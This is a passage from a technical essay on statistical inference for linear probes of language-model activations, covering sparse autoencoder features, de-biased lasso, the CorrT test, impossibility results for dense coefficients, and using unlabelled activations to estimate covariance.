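Directions with small eigenvalues carry information that the network uses for its own predictions, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by dropping them without losing that information. Quemy found that a model needs 70–90% of the residual stream's width to keep its perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error, within 5% of normal. In OLMo-2-7B, Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the 50 directions with the most variance, and accuracy on a science quiz stayed at 97.0%. When they kept only those 50, it fell to 30.8%.

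Predicting a particular label may require far fewer directions than the whole network uses. Quemy could predict GPT-2 small's uncertainty about the next token from only six learned coordinates. These coordinates were nonlinear functions of the activations, so a linear probe might need more than six directions.

The TwoNN estimator infers the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Quemy's estimates for GPT-2 small were all in the low teens. Such estimates can look more encouraging than they are, because a set of points can have a low intrinsic dimension and still vary in every linear direction. For example, suppose t is uniform between 0 and 2π, and the activations are √2 times cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 2048t. These points lie on a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But their covariance matrix is the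 4,096-dimensional identity, and a linear probe still has 4,096 weights to estimate.

### Light tails and independent examples

Massive activations also strain the assumption of light tails. Any bounded variable is technically sub-Gaussian, but the guarantees weaken as its extreme values get larger relative to its standard deviation. If a coordinate is zero on 99% of examples and takes one fixed value on the rest, that value is ten standard deviations from zero. Among 300 examples it should occur about three times, so those three examples determine the estimated coefficient, and the normal approximation is poor. (A "heavy-tailed spectrum", a phrase common in this literature, is something else. It means that the eigenvalues follow a power law, which can happen even when the activations are perfectly Gaussian.)

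The assumption of light tails is probably the easiest to relax. *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (2026) develops the theory for heavier tails, again with β as the best linear predictor. Researchers can also check directly for extreme values, but they can't check directly whether β is sparse.

The examples in probing datasets are often not independent because of how the datasets are built. Wang and colleagues' training set pairs each sentence with its scrambled copy, and many smaller datasets are made by filling a few templates with different words. The usual standard error is calculated as if all these examples were independent.

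### Sparse autoencoder features as regressors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to offer the sparsity that raw activations lack. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders, for example, have four times as many features as the activations have coordinates (16,384 features for Llama-3.1-8B), and 64 features are active on any token. A researcher could fit the probe to the feature values instead of the activations. The larger d matters little to the sparsity condition, since log d rises only from 8.3 to 9.7.

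Sparse activity does not imply a sparse β. Sparse activity, the sense of sparsity in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, means that each input has few active features, whereas a sparse β means that few features matter for the label across all inputs. Suppose the label is "this text mentions a city" and the dictionary has a separate feature for each of 1,000 cities. A typical text activates at most one of these features, yet all 1,000 have non-zero coefficients. If each of the 300 examples mentions at most one city, at least 700 of the features are never active, so the data contain no information about their coefficients.

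The evidence on β in this basis is mixed. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, the probe on SAE features had a few large weights and the rest near zero, as hoped, but was less accurate than the probe on the residual stream, possibly because the dictionary loses information. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. If the label depends on the variance they miss, the global null could be true for the features but false for the activations.

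*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) found a much denser signal. The study tested how well SAE features of Pythia-70M predict the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. The dictionary has 32,768 features, far more than the number of sentences, so the study kept only the 512 with the highest average activation.

His method, model-X knockoffs, creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but no connection to the label beyond what the originals provide. He fitted an ℓ1-penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 variables and kept the features whose weights exceeded those of their copies by a large enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features. For this dataset, √n / log d is 10, so if most of those features are real, k is more than ten times as large.

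The 10% is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these 129 features are false discoveries, although Enkhbayar suggests it does. It also depends on how well a Gaussian distribution describes the features, which is doubtful because many of them are usually zero. A feature with no relation to the label should do worse than its copy about half the time, yet Enkhbayar interprets the features that did worse as actively misleading.

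Features can also be correlated, or one concept can be split between them. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is 3.2 times what it would be without the correlation, so both coefficients may be non-significant even though the pair is clearly significant. A joint test of the pair can detect this, but only if the researcher knew in advance to group them.

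The features can change when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds, then ranked the features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, because each autoencoder used a different set of features to reconstruct the first principal component. Removing that component before training raised the share of matching top-50 features to 73–99.5% in the affected models, but the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. The null hypothesis for an autoencoder feature's coefficient is that the feature adds nothing to the others in its dictionary, so retraining with a different seed changes the hypothesis being tested.

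### Testing thousands of features at once

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, avoids most of these difficulties by testing associations instead of regression coefficients. He reanalysed an experiment in which 1,033 people saw one of two versions of a tweet and then explained in their own words why someone had joined a political campaign. Carlson ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of 12,005 SAE features were active anywhere in each answer. For each feature, he tested whether its probability of being active differed between the two groups.

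This doesn't require inverting Σ or assuming that β is sparse. The remaining problem is the number of tests. Carlson's procedure controls the probability of making m or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses m. To find the threshold, it multiplies each answer's centred feature values by a random normal number, recomputes all 12,005 test statistics and records the m-th largest. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold. Multiplying all of an answer's feature values by the same number preserves the correlations between features.

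With m = 1, the method found two features, both related to mentions of articles. A simple Bonferroni correction would have found the same two. With m = 5, the method found 11, including one for mentions of a prestigious author or institution. For this longer list, the method guarantees at most a 5% chance of five or more false discoveries, so up to four of the 11 could be false without contradicting the guarantee.

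The guarantee is also asymptotic and holds only for small, fixed m. The proof requires (log dn)⁵/n to approach zero, and here the ratio is about 1,100. As with the sparsity condition for the de-biased lasso, the method may work well even when this condition is far from met, but the theorem gives little assurance at this sample size.

### Use of de-biased inference on probes

No published study appears to have applied de-biased inference to the weights of a probe on a neural network. Formal tests of any kind are rare in this field. Lee and colleagues' survey of the linear representation hypothesis lists two papers that test the hypothesis statistically and dozens that assume it to justify a method.

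*Statistical control for spatio-temporal MEG/EEG source imaging with desparsified multi-task Lasso* (2020) uses the de-biased lasso to locate brain activity from sensors outside the head. It first groups the candidate locations into clusters, which reduces both d and the correlations, and then tests the clusters. It repeats the analysis with 100 clusterings and combines the p-values, so that the result depends less on any one clustering. *Spatially relaxed inference on high-dimensional linear models* (2021) develops the theory of this approach, which tolerates small errors in location. In a brain map, a false positive next to a truly active region does little harm. The coordinates of a residual stream have no spatial neighbours, so if a researcher clustered them by correlation, a significant result would show that a group matters but not which of its coordinates do.

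## What any test can achieve without a sparse direction

The de-biased lasso needs β to be sparse, and dense activations give little reason to expect that. Bradic and colleagues worked out how well any test of a single coefficient can do without that assumption. They found that the difficulty depends on s, the number of non-zeros in the matching row of the precision matrix Ω, and not on k, the number of non-zeros in β.

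### The smallest detectable coefficient

Their result assumes Gaussian activations and normal errors. The eigenvalues of Σ must lie between two positive constants, and the noise level and the length of β must stay below fixed bounds. The smallest coefficient that a valid test can reliably detect is then of order

1/√n + s log d / n.

The first term is the usual sampling error. The second arises only when the researcher does not know the row of Ω. It is smaller than the first when s is below √n / log d, which is about 4 for 1,000 examples and d = 4,096.

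This is the earlier formula for the length of confidence intervals, with s in place of k. Cai and Guo (2015) derived the earlier formula in *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* for a sparse β and a possibly dense Ω. So when Ω is unknown, the usual accuracy requires at least one of β and Ω to be sparse.

A comparison of two cases shows where the second term comes from. In case A, coordinate j has a real coefficient h and is uncorrelated with the other coordinates:

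y = h·xⱼ + e.

In case B, βⱼ is zero, but xⱼ and the label both depend on the same m other coordinates, which are independent and have variance 1:

xⱼ = √(h/m) · (sum of the m coordinates) + noise,

y = √(h/m) · (the same sum) + noise.

The covariance between xⱼ and the label is h in both cases, because m × (h/m) = h. To tell the cases apart, a test has to detect the m coordinates. Each has a correlation of only about √(h/m) with xⱼ and with the label, while chance correlations among d coordinates reach about √(2 log d / n). The m coordinates therefore cannot be detected when h is below roughly m log d / n. The row of Ω has m + 1 non-zeros in case B, which gives the second term of the formula.

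For example, let n = 1,000, m = 30 and h = 0.1. Each hidden correlation is about 0.06, and the largest chance correlation is about 0.13, so none of the 30 coordinates stands out. But the apparent coefficient of 0.1 is about three standard errors from zero.

### Valid tests without power

Bradic and colleagues prove a result they call uniform non-testability. In large samples, every test that is valid at level α for all rows with up to s non-zeros has power of at most α against every alternative in which the row has at most s/2 non-zeros and the coefficient differs from its null value by less than a small constant times s log d / n. Against these alternatives, a valid 5% test rejects the false null at most 5% of the time, which is also the limit for a true null. This is stronger than the usual lower bound in statistics, which shows that every valid test does badly against at least one alternative,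 which may be an unusual one. For differences below a small multiple of 1/√n, they prove that the power is at most 2α.

A valid test always exists, even if it only ignores the data and rejects at random, but without a sparse direction valid tests lose their power. A test that often rejects in case A must reject about as often in some version of case B, where the null is true. The de-biased lasso's false positives with correlated coordinates are an example. A different estimator could avoid them only by losing power against real coefficients of similar size.

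The problem remains even if extremely dense β is ruled out. Bradic and colleagues note that the rate stays the same when k is at most of order n / log d, because the proof puts the signal in about s/2 coordinates.

### What this means for 1,000 examples

For 1,000 examples and d = 4,096, n / log d is about 120. If the row of Ω has 120 non-zeros, the second term of the formula is 1. When the noise and the coordinate both have variance 1, a coefficient of 1 would by itself explain half of the label's variance. If all 4,096 entries are non-zero, the term is 34, so the formula guarantees no power against any plausible coefficient. Reducing the term to 1 would require about 34,000 labelled examples, and reducing it to the size of the usual sampling error would require more than a billion.

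These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The impossibility proof doesn't directly cover a fully dense row, because it requires s log d / n to be at most 1/4, which allows at most 30 non-zeros here, and s to be smaller than √d, which is 64. But a test that is valid for all rows must also be valid for rows with 30 non-zeros, so the limit carries over to dense rows. The constant in the theorem is below 1/30, so for 1,000 examples the theorem rules out power only against coefficients below about 0.008, which are much smaller than the usual standard error of 0.03.

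The argument behind case B also weakens when m is much larger than √d, because many small correlations can be detectable together. If the researcher knows that the other coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the part of the covariance between xⱼ and the label that passes through those coordinates is a sum of products of covariances. An average over pairs of examples estimates this sum with an error of about √d / n, which is 0.06 for 1,000 examples and 0.21 for 300. Testing may therefore still be possible with a dense row, but this method requires knowing the covariance of the other coordinates.

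Bradic and colleagues also construct a test that achieves the rate, which they describe as purely of theoretical interest. To use it, the researcher must know s and the bounds on the eigenvalues, the noise and β. Even with s = 1 and nearly equal eigenvalues, their theorem requires close to 90 million examples.

### When β is long

The formula treats the length of β as fixed. If the length grows, the first term becomes ‖β‖/√n, and once ‖β‖ is of order √n, no valid test can reliably detect even a coefficient of fixed size. This holds even if the labels contain no noise and the researcher knows that Σ is the identity matrix, as long as d is more than twice n. The other coefficients' contribution to the label acts as noise because the sample is too small to estimate it. But if β is sparse and the labels contain no noise, standard methods can recover β exactly, whatever its length.

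A yes/no label has a variance of at most 1/4, and that variance is at least ‖β‖² times the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. With the power-law exponent of 1.15 from the previous section, that eigenvalue is about 0.05 when the coordinates have an average variance of 1, so ‖β‖ is at most about 2.2. If the smallest eigenvalues of real activations are lower than the power law predicts, β can be longer and the test less accurate.

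### The CorrT test

Zhu and Bradic's CorrT test can use sparsity in either β or the row of Ω. To test βⱼ = 0, it proceeds in three steps:

1. Regress the label on all the other coordinates and keep the residuals rᵢ.
2. Regress coordinate j on the same coordinates and keep the residuals zᵢ.
3. Compute T = Σ rᵢzᵢ / √(Σ rᵢ²zᵢ²) and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

If both regressions were exact, the average of the products rᵢzᵢ would be βⱼ times the variance of zᵢ, and so would be zero under the null. With a few hundred examples, at least one regression is likely to be poor, but the test needs only one of them to be good.

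Suppose the row of Ω is sparse, so the regression for coordinate j is accurate, but β is dense, so the regression for the label leaves most of the signal in the residuals rᵢ. These residuals depend only on the labels and the other coordinates. Under the null, neither contains any information about zᵢ, the part of coordinate j that the other coordinates can't predict, so the products rᵢzᵢ still average zero. If instead β is sparse and the row is dense, the residuals rᵢ are close to pure noise, and the products average zero whatever combination of activations zᵢ is.

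The correct standard error depends on which regression is estimated well. The denominator of T accounts for this because it measures the spread of the products, including any signal left in rᵢ. The standard error of the de-biased test in the earlier example omitted that signal.

Unlike an ordinary lasso, each of the two regressions minimises the sum of absolute coefficients under three constraints. The residuals must be nearly uncorrelated with every coordinate, which limits the effect of errors in the other regression. No single residual may be very large, so that one example can't dominate T. The residuals must also keep a minimum share of the original variance, so that the denominator doesn't vanish.

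The limit on each residual is √n / (log n)² times the standard deviation of the variable being predicted. This is very tight in small samples, at about 0.53 standard deviations for 300 examples and 0.66 for 1,000. Many normal residuals are larger than that, so the true coefficients would usually violate the constraint. For a coordinate that is uncorrelated with the rest, the limit exceeds the largest expected residual only at around a million examples.

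If β and the row of Ω are both dense, CorrT can fail in the same way as the de-biased lasso. In the earlier example, xⱼ and the label shared a component u that was spread over 4,095 coordinates. If both regressions select no coordinates, then with 300 examples T averages about 7 even though βⱼ is zero.

### CorrT's sparsity condition

The proof that CorrT is valid requires one of the two regressions to have well under √n / (log d)^(5/2) non-zero coefficients, with log n in place of log d if n is larger than d. The table compares this limit with the two thresholds from the detection rate, for d = 4,096.

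| Labelled examples (n) | n / log d | √n / log d | CorrT's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 36 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 12 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 12,000 | 38 | 0.70 |

CorrT's bound on the number of non-zero coefficients reaches 1 only at about 330,000 examples. Below that, the bound taken literally allows none, so either coordinate j must be uncorrelated with every other coordinate, or no other coordinate can help to predict the label. The bound's constants are unspecified, so the test may work well beyond it, but the theorem does not guarantee that the test works on a typical probing dataset.

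CorrT allows the noise variance to change with the activations, which matters for yes/no labels. But its proof for a sparse row requires the unpredictable part of coordinate j to average zero at every value of the other coordinates and of the label's noise. This condition is stronger than being uncorrelated with them, and a label that depends nonlinearly on xⱼ can violate it even when βⱼ = 0.

### Error rates and power of CorrT

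Zhu and Bradic's simulations with 200 examples and 500 coordinates, described earlier, covered six combinations of activation and noise distributions and nine values of k. On average, CorrT rejected a true null at the nominal 5% level in 5.2% of datasets when the coordinates were uncorrelated and in 7.4% when neighbouring coordinates had a correlation of −0.5. The second average covers 1,800 datasets, so its excess over 5% is unlikely to be due to chance.

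Each row of Ω had at most three non-zeros in all of these simulations. That exceeds CorrT's theoretical bound, which is 0.15 for this n and d, so the bound looks too strict for weakly connected coordinates. But the simulations don't test CorrT when β and Ω are both dense, as they probably are for the residual stream.

When only three coefficients were non-zero, CorrT had about the same power as the de-biased lasso. Zhu and Bradic prove that this holds in general for sufficiently sparse β, if the row of Ω is also sparse. They also prove that, if the row is sparse, CorrT can detect coefficients of order 1/√n when β has many small entries, with or without a few large ones. In the simulations with 200 and 500 non-zero coefficients, CorrT's power rose quickly as the tested coefficient moved away from the null value.

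However, a coefficient of order 1/√n is large for a dense β. In the earlier example, β explained half the label's variance and was spread evenly over 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, so each coefficient was 0.011 times the label's standard deviation. With 1,000 examples, even an ideal version of CorrT would detect a given coefficient only about 6% of the time, and 80% power would take about 64,000 examples. CorrT can avoid many of the false positives that a dense β causes, but it can't reliably detect the individual weights of such a β in a dataset of ordinary size.

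Searching over many coordinates raises the threshold for significance. In the breast cancer data, CorrT's largest reported statistic was 4.69 in absolute value, for the gene IGF2R, just below the 4.71 that a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 genes requires.

### Directions fixed in advance

Researchers often care about a direction in activation space, such as a "truth" direction from an earlier study, more than about a single coordinate. Zhu and Bradic's restructured regression tests whether vᵀβ has a given value for any direction v that the researcher fixed in advance. For a v of length 1, it replaces each activation vector x by the projection t = vᵀx and a list w of 4,095 coordinates for the space perpendicular to v. The model becomes

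y = (vᵀβ)·t + wᵀπ + e,

where π contains the coefficients of β in the perpendicular space. The hypothesis now concerns the coefficient of t. As in CorrT, the test regresses both the label and t on w, and multiplies the residuals. The statistic is √n times the correlation between the two sets of residuals.

Rotating the axes usually makes a sparse β dense, which ruled out this approach for the de-biased lasso. A dense β does no harm here, because the label regression needn't be accurate. But the regression of t on w must be sparse, with far fewer than √n / log d non-zero coefficients.

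This condition holds exactly if v is an eigenvector of Σ, because t is then uncorrelated with w. For other directions, whether it holds depends on the axes the researcher chooses for the perpendicular space. Some choice of axes always makes the regression depend on a single coordinate, but finding it requires knowing Σ.

In the earlier simulations with 100 examples and 500 coordinates, the restructured test had Type I error rates of 3.6–7.4% across all four combinations of sparse and dense β with sparse and dense v. The rate was 5.6% when both were dense, the case where the de-biased lasso had failed most badly. But that dense v was an easy direction to test because it gave every coordinate the same weight, which made it nearly an eigenvector of the simulation's covariance matrix. Zhu and Bradic prove that the test is valid for any β and v when the regression of t on w is sparse, but their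 proof of high power when Σ is unknown also requires β and v to be sparse.

*Debiased Prediction Inference with Non-sparse Loadings in Misspecified High-dimensional Regression Models* (2025) extends de-biasing to dense directions. It covers cases where the linear model is wrong and β is only the best linear predictor, as it is for most probes. But it needs both β and Ω to be sparse. Specifically, k and s√k must both be well below √n / log d. With 1,000 examples, that allows hardly more than one non-zero coefficient.

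### Unknown sparsity

A researcher rarely knows k or s. A confidence interval for a single coefficient can't adapt its length to an unknown k if it must stay valid for k well above √n / log d.

If an interval must be valid for every β with up to 40 non-zero coefficients, then with 1,000 examples the formula makes it about ten times as long as the usual sampling error, up to constants. Cai and Guo prove that the interval must be of that order even if β has only one non-zero coefficient and all the coordinates are uncorrelated. An interval much shorter in this easy case would cover the true coefficient too rarely in some harder case that looks the same in the data.

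Bradic and colleagues prove the same for s. An interval that is valid for all rows with up to s non-zeros can't become shorter in order of magnitude when the true row is much sparser. They also show that uniform non-testability is equivalent to a complete lack of such adaptation, so no other special structure in β or Σ allows a shorter interval either. The assumption that makes a short interval valid must therefore come from outside the labelled data.

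Dense directions are harder still. For the sum of all the coefficients, the best interval has length of order k√(log d / n), and Cai and Guo show that adaptation fails even when k is tiny. With 1,000 examples, the length would be about 0.09 if the researcher knew that k was 1, and about 1.8 if the interval had to allow for k = 20. If k is really 1, knowing the noise level and that Σ is the identity matrix would reduce the 1.8 to about 0.8. These figures leave out constants.

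Real directions usually have entries of many different sizes, which this theory doesn't cover. *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (Xie and Huang, 2026) allows any direction when the activations are Gaussian, Σ is unknown and an upper limit on k is known. Its test uses a de-biased estimate for the direction's large entries and the plain lasso for the small ones, where de-biasing would add too much noise. If the upper limit on k is at most of order √n / log d, no test can improve on this one by more than logarithmic factors.

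For upper limits between √n / log d and n / log d, or about 4 to 120 with 1,000 examples, computing time may also become an obstacle. Xie and Huang show that tests based on low-degree polynomials, a class that includes many practical algorithms, can't improve on their test by more than logarithmic factors. For directions with a few entries of equal size, they also show that a fast test that did better would solve a form of sparse canonical correlation analysis, the problem of finding small groups of variables in two datasets that correlate with each other. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can solve this problem when the correlations are weak. The search for hidden coordinates in case B is similar. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) still lists optimal inference for quantities like vᵀβ as a direction for future research.

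Xie and Huang find, however, that if Σ is known and diagonal, the formula for the best possible accuracy at smaller k also holds for k between √n / log d and n / log d, and that a fast test achieves this accuracy up to logarithmic factors.

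## Using unlabelled activations to learn the covariance

Most of the limits in the previous section come from not knowing Ω, and 300 labelled examples are too few to estimate it. But Σ depends only on the activations, so a researcher can estimate it without labels. Running Llama-3.1-8B on a 20-token statement takes about 3 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations, so a data-centre GPU can process 100,000 statements in a few minutes. Unlabelled data is easier to get than labels in other fields too. Cai and Guo (2018), in *Semi-supervised Inference for Explained Variance in High-dimensional Linear Regression and Its Applications*, give the example of health records, where software extracts the patient data automatically but labelling the outcomes is slow and expensive.

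### An unbiased estimate for any β

Suppose first that the researcher knows Ω exactly. They split the labelled examples into two halves and fit any probe b to the first half, by the lasso, ridge regression or any other method. Then, for a direction v fixed in advance, they compute one number for each example in the second half:

ψ = vᵀb + vᵀΩx(y − xᵀb).

The second half had no influence on b, so b acts as a constant there. Since E[xy] = Σβ, the mean of ψ is

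E[ψ] = vᵀb + vᵀΩ(Σβ − Σb) = vᵀb + vᵀ(β − b) = vᵀβ.

Each ψ therefore has mean exactly vᵀβ, however inaccurate the probe is. The values are independent, so an ordinary t test on their average is valid in large samples if their variance is finite. β can be sparse or dense, and the label needn't be a linear function of the activations, because the derivation uses only Σβ = E[xy]. The variance of the noise can also change with x, because the test computes its standard error from the spread of the ψ values.

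A bad probe costs precision instead. If the activations and errors are Gaussian, the variance of ψ is

(vᵀΩv) × (mean squared error of b on new examples) + (vᵀ(β − b))².

The mean squared error includes any signal that the probe missed. Leaving out that signal made the de-biased lasso's standard error too small when β was dense.

The simplest choice is b = 0, which needs no fitting and no split. The estimate is then the average of vᵀΩx·y over all 300 examples, and Bradic and colleagues proved that its error is of order 1/√n at any sparsity. Fitting a probe on half the labels leaves only 150 for the average. This doubles the variance, so the split makes the estimate more precise only if the probe explains more than half of the label's variance on new examples. A researcher can recover most of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates, although the two are not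 exactly independent.

Without the split, the error from fitting the probe and the error from correcting it depend on each other. This is why Javanmard and Montanari had to assume β was sparse even when the covariance was known.

None of this makes the small individual coefficients of a dense β detectable with 300 labels.

### The number of unlabelled inputs

In practice, the researcher replaces Ω with an estimate M from N unlabelled inputs. The mean of ψ becomes

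vᵀβ + vᵀ(MΣ − I)(β − b).

The bias is the error in the covariance model multiplied by the error in the probe. *CAD* (Celentano and Montanari, 2021) obtains the same kind of product for Gaussian features. If N is larger than d, M can be the inverse of the sample covariance matrix. This is equivalent to running the nodewise regressions by ordinary least squares, so the rows of Ω don't have to be sparse.

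How large must N be? The following is an original estimate, not a published result. Transform the activations so that Σ is the identity matrix, and write the sample covariance as I + E. The error in its inverse is then

(I + E)⁻¹ − I = −E + E² − …

The first term contributes an average over N inputs, which has an error of order 1/√N. This error is small compared with the standard error from the labels, of order 1/√n, when N is well above n. The second term requires a larger N, because E can stretch a vector by about √(d/N), so E² can contribute a bias of order d/N. This bias is small compared with 1/√n only when N is well above d√n, which is about 71,000 in the running example.

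If all constants in the bound are set to 1, the bias at N = 71,000 could be as large as one standard error, which would raise the Type I error rate of a 5% test to 17%. With 710,000 inputs, the bias is at most a tenth of a standard error, and the Type I error rate is at most 5.1%. Computing activations for 710,000 short statements takes well under an hour on one GPU.

This is a worst case, and Gaussian activations do much better. For them, M is on average N/(N − d − 1) times Ω, so the systematic part of the bias is

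(d + 1)/(N − d − 1) × vᵀ(β − b).

Multiplying M by (N − d − 1)/N removes the bias. A test of vᵀβ = 0 with b = 0 doesn't need this correction, because rescaling M doesn't change the t statistic. Random variation in the unlabelled sample still adds error. The variance of this error is about n/N times the sampling variance of the estimate, multiplied by the linearly predictable share of the label's variance. The noise in M also widens the confidence interval by a factor of about √(N/(N − d)).

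The table applies these formulas to 300 labels, b = 0 and a predictable share of one half.

| Unlabelled inputs (N) | Interval width relative to known Ω | Type I error at nominal 5%, Gaussian activations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 | 5.3% |
| 8,192 | 1.4 | 5.2% |
| 20,000 | 1.1 | 5.1% |
| 71,000 | 1.03 | 5.0% |

For Gaussian activations, the test is nearly valid once N exceeds d, and the main reason to collect more inputs is to increase the test's power. The figure of 71,000 is a guide for non-Gaussian activations, where the E² term may do more than rescale the estimate.

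N is the number of independent inputs. A text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 activation vectors, but they are strongly related, so they count as far fewer than 1,000 inputs. If the probe reads the last token of each statement, the unlabelled activations should also come from the last tokens of separate statements.

Bradic and colleagues warn against using b = 0 when M is a penalised estimate of Ω, such as one from the graphical lasso. The penalty shrinks the entries of M towards zero, and with b = 0 there is no fitted probe to reduce the resulting bias.

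### Unlabelled inputs from a different distribution

Javanmard and Montanari assume that the labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same distribution, as do Cai and Guo. If the unlabelled inputs have a different covariance, M converges to the wrong matrix, and the bias vᵀ(MΣ − I)(β − b) doesn't shrink as N grows. More labels make the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same.

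A small difference between the covariances of the labelled and unlabelled inputs can make the test reject a true null far too often. Suppose two coordinates with variance 1 have a correlation of 0.5 among the labelled inputs and 0.3 among the unlabelled ones. The label is the second coordinate plus noise of variance 1, so the true first coefficient is zero. With b = 0 and unlimited unlabelled data, the estimate of the first coefficient has mean 0.22 and, with 300 labels, a standard error of 0.08. A nominal 5% test then rejects the true null about 78% of the time.

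This mistake is easy to make with probing datasets, because activations on random web text have a different covariance from activations on templated or hand-picked statements. The safest design is to build a large pool of inputs first and then label a random sample from it. This works for templates that can generate many more statements, but not for a fixed collection of a few hundred hand-written examples. For such a collection, it is also unclear what population β describes.

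Researchers often balance the classes in the labelled set, while the unlabelled inputs have some other proportion of "yes" cases. If the activations have the same covariance within both classes, this difference in proportion changes Σ only by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the class means. E[xy] is proportional to Δ, and the inverse of the changed matrix maps Δ to a multiple of the original β. With b = 0, a test of vᵀβ = 0 therefore remains valid, but the estimated size of a non-zero effect is wrong.

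The researcher can also use the labelled activations to partly check whether M equals Ω. If it does, (vᵀMx)(xᵀc) has mean vᵀc for any fixed vector c. The researcher can test this with c = b on the second half of the labelled set, without using its labels. A rejection indicates a mismatch, but the test can miss a mismatch that affects only the part of β that b failed to capture.

### Near-singular covariance

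A correct Ω doesn't guarantee a useful interval. If qᵢ is the i-th principal component and λᵢ its variance, then

vᵀΩv = Σᵢ (vᵀqᵢ)²/λᵢ,

and the standard error is proportional to the square root of this sum. For a direction that is itself a principal component, the small eigenvalue is not really a handicap. A component with little variance has a wide interval, but it also needs a large coefficient to affect the label. With b = 0 and 300 labels, the test has 80% power for any component that explains about 2.6% of the label's variance, whatever its eigenvalue.

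Directions that mix components are difficult to test because even a small share along a low-variance component can greatly increase the standard error. Suppose v has 99% of its squared length along a component with variance 1 and the other 1% along a component with variance 0.0001. Then vᵀΩv is about 101, so the standard error is about ten times what the first component alone would give. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are probably also mixtures like this, since they have small entries on many components.

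A researcher can stabilise the interval by using M = (Σ + κI)⁻¹, with a penalty κ > 0, but this changes the hypothesis being tested. With b = 0, the average of vᵀMx·y estimates vᵀMΣβ for any M that doesn't depend on the labelled data. With this M, vᵀMΣβ is the coefficient that ridge regression would give with unlimited labels. A t test of whether this ridge coefficient is zero is valid, and the interval stays narrow even if some eigenvalues of Σ are almost zero. As κ grows, the ridge coefficient moves from the coefficient vᵀβ towards a multiple of the association vᵀΣβ. It can be non-zero when vᵀβ is zero, so rejecting the hypothesis that it is zero doesn't show that v adds information beyond the rest of the layer.

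### Using the same labels to fit and correct

Splitting the examples is wasteful when labels are scarce. Other methods use all the examples together and calculate how much the overlap distorts the estimate. The theory behind them mostly covers the proportional regime, where d and n grow together.

Bellec and Zhang (2019), in *De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models*, correct a probe b fitted on all n examples as follows:

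vᵀb + [vᵀΩXᵀ(y − Xb) + A]/(n − df).

Here df is the effective degrees of freedom, which for the lasso is the number of selected coordinates, and A is another adjustment computable from the data. Dividing by n − df extends the lasso's 1 − k̂/n correction to other penalties. Celentano and Montanari explain that a training example's residual is approximately 1 − df/n times what it would have been if the probe had been fitted without that example. The formula therefore approximates holding out each example in turn, without refitting the probe 300 times.

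The correction makes little difference for a very sparse β. According to Bellec and Zhang, it becomes necessary for the lasso when β has about n^(2/3) non-zero coefficients, up to logarithmic factors. For 300 examples, n^(2/3) is about 45.

The theorem requires Gaussian activations with a known Σ, and it covers most directions v but not all. If d is at least n, the penalty must also be strongly convex, as in ridge regression. The theorem covers the lasso only under extra conditions. The split-sample test needs neither Gaussian activations nor a special penalty, and it works for every fixed direction with finite variance. If β is dense and the activations vary equally in all directions, the extra complexity also gains very little over b = 0, since only about 7% of β can be learned from 300 examples. Ridge regression can do better when the signal lies in the directions with the most variance.

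### Correcting for an inaccurate covariance model

Bellec and Zhang's correction treats Ω as known. Celentano and Montanari study what happens when its estimate has errors comparable to those of the probe. They identify two ways in which the errors can line up and produce bias:

- Penalties can shrink the probe and the covariance model in the same direction. Using separate examples for the two fits doesn't prevent this.
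- The two fits can share examples, so that chance patterns in the activations affect both.

Their estimator, the correlation adjusted debiased lasso (CAD), subtracts an estimate of this bias. In one case it covers, the labelled and unlabelled inputs together outnumber the coordinates by a fixed percentage, so the covariance model can be fitted by ordinary least squares, without shrinkage. If the unlabelled pool includes all the labelled inputs, the final adjustment in CAD multiplies the estimate by 1 − df/N. With 60 selected coordinates, this changes the estimate by less than 0.1% when N = 71,000 and by 10% when N = 600.

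Celentano and Montanari ran simulations with 400 coordinates, 200 labelled examples and 600 inputs for the covariance model. The lasso and the standard de-biased estimate both had biases about as large as the true coefficient. Adjusting for degrees of freedom in both regressions reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, while CAD was nearly unbiased over 500 repetitions.

Celentano and Montanari's theorem doesn't yet provide p-values. It bounds the error of the estimate, but they expect the true error to be much smaller and advise against building intervals from the bound. The estimates looked approximately normal in simulations, but the paper leaves a proof of normality to future work. For a probing study whose forward passes take little compute, it is easier to make N so large that the adjustment hardly matters.

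### De-biasing without an estimate of Σ

Li and Sur (2023), in *Spectrum-Aware Debiasing*, avoid estimating Σ altogether. Their corrected estimate is

b + Xᵀ(y − Xb)/a,

where the number a depends on the eigenvalues of XᵀX and on the penalty. For ridge regression, correcting b in this way just multiplies it by a constant. Given the activations, the expected value of the result is Vβ, where V stretches or shrinks β by a different factor along each principal component of the sample. Li and Sur choose a so that these factors average 1. In the running example, 3,796 of the factors are zero, because the 300 examples don't vary in those directions. As the ridge penalty approaches zero, the other 300 factors all become 4,096/300, or 13.7. This is the same multiplier that corrected the shortest perfect solution for uncorrelated Gaussian activations.

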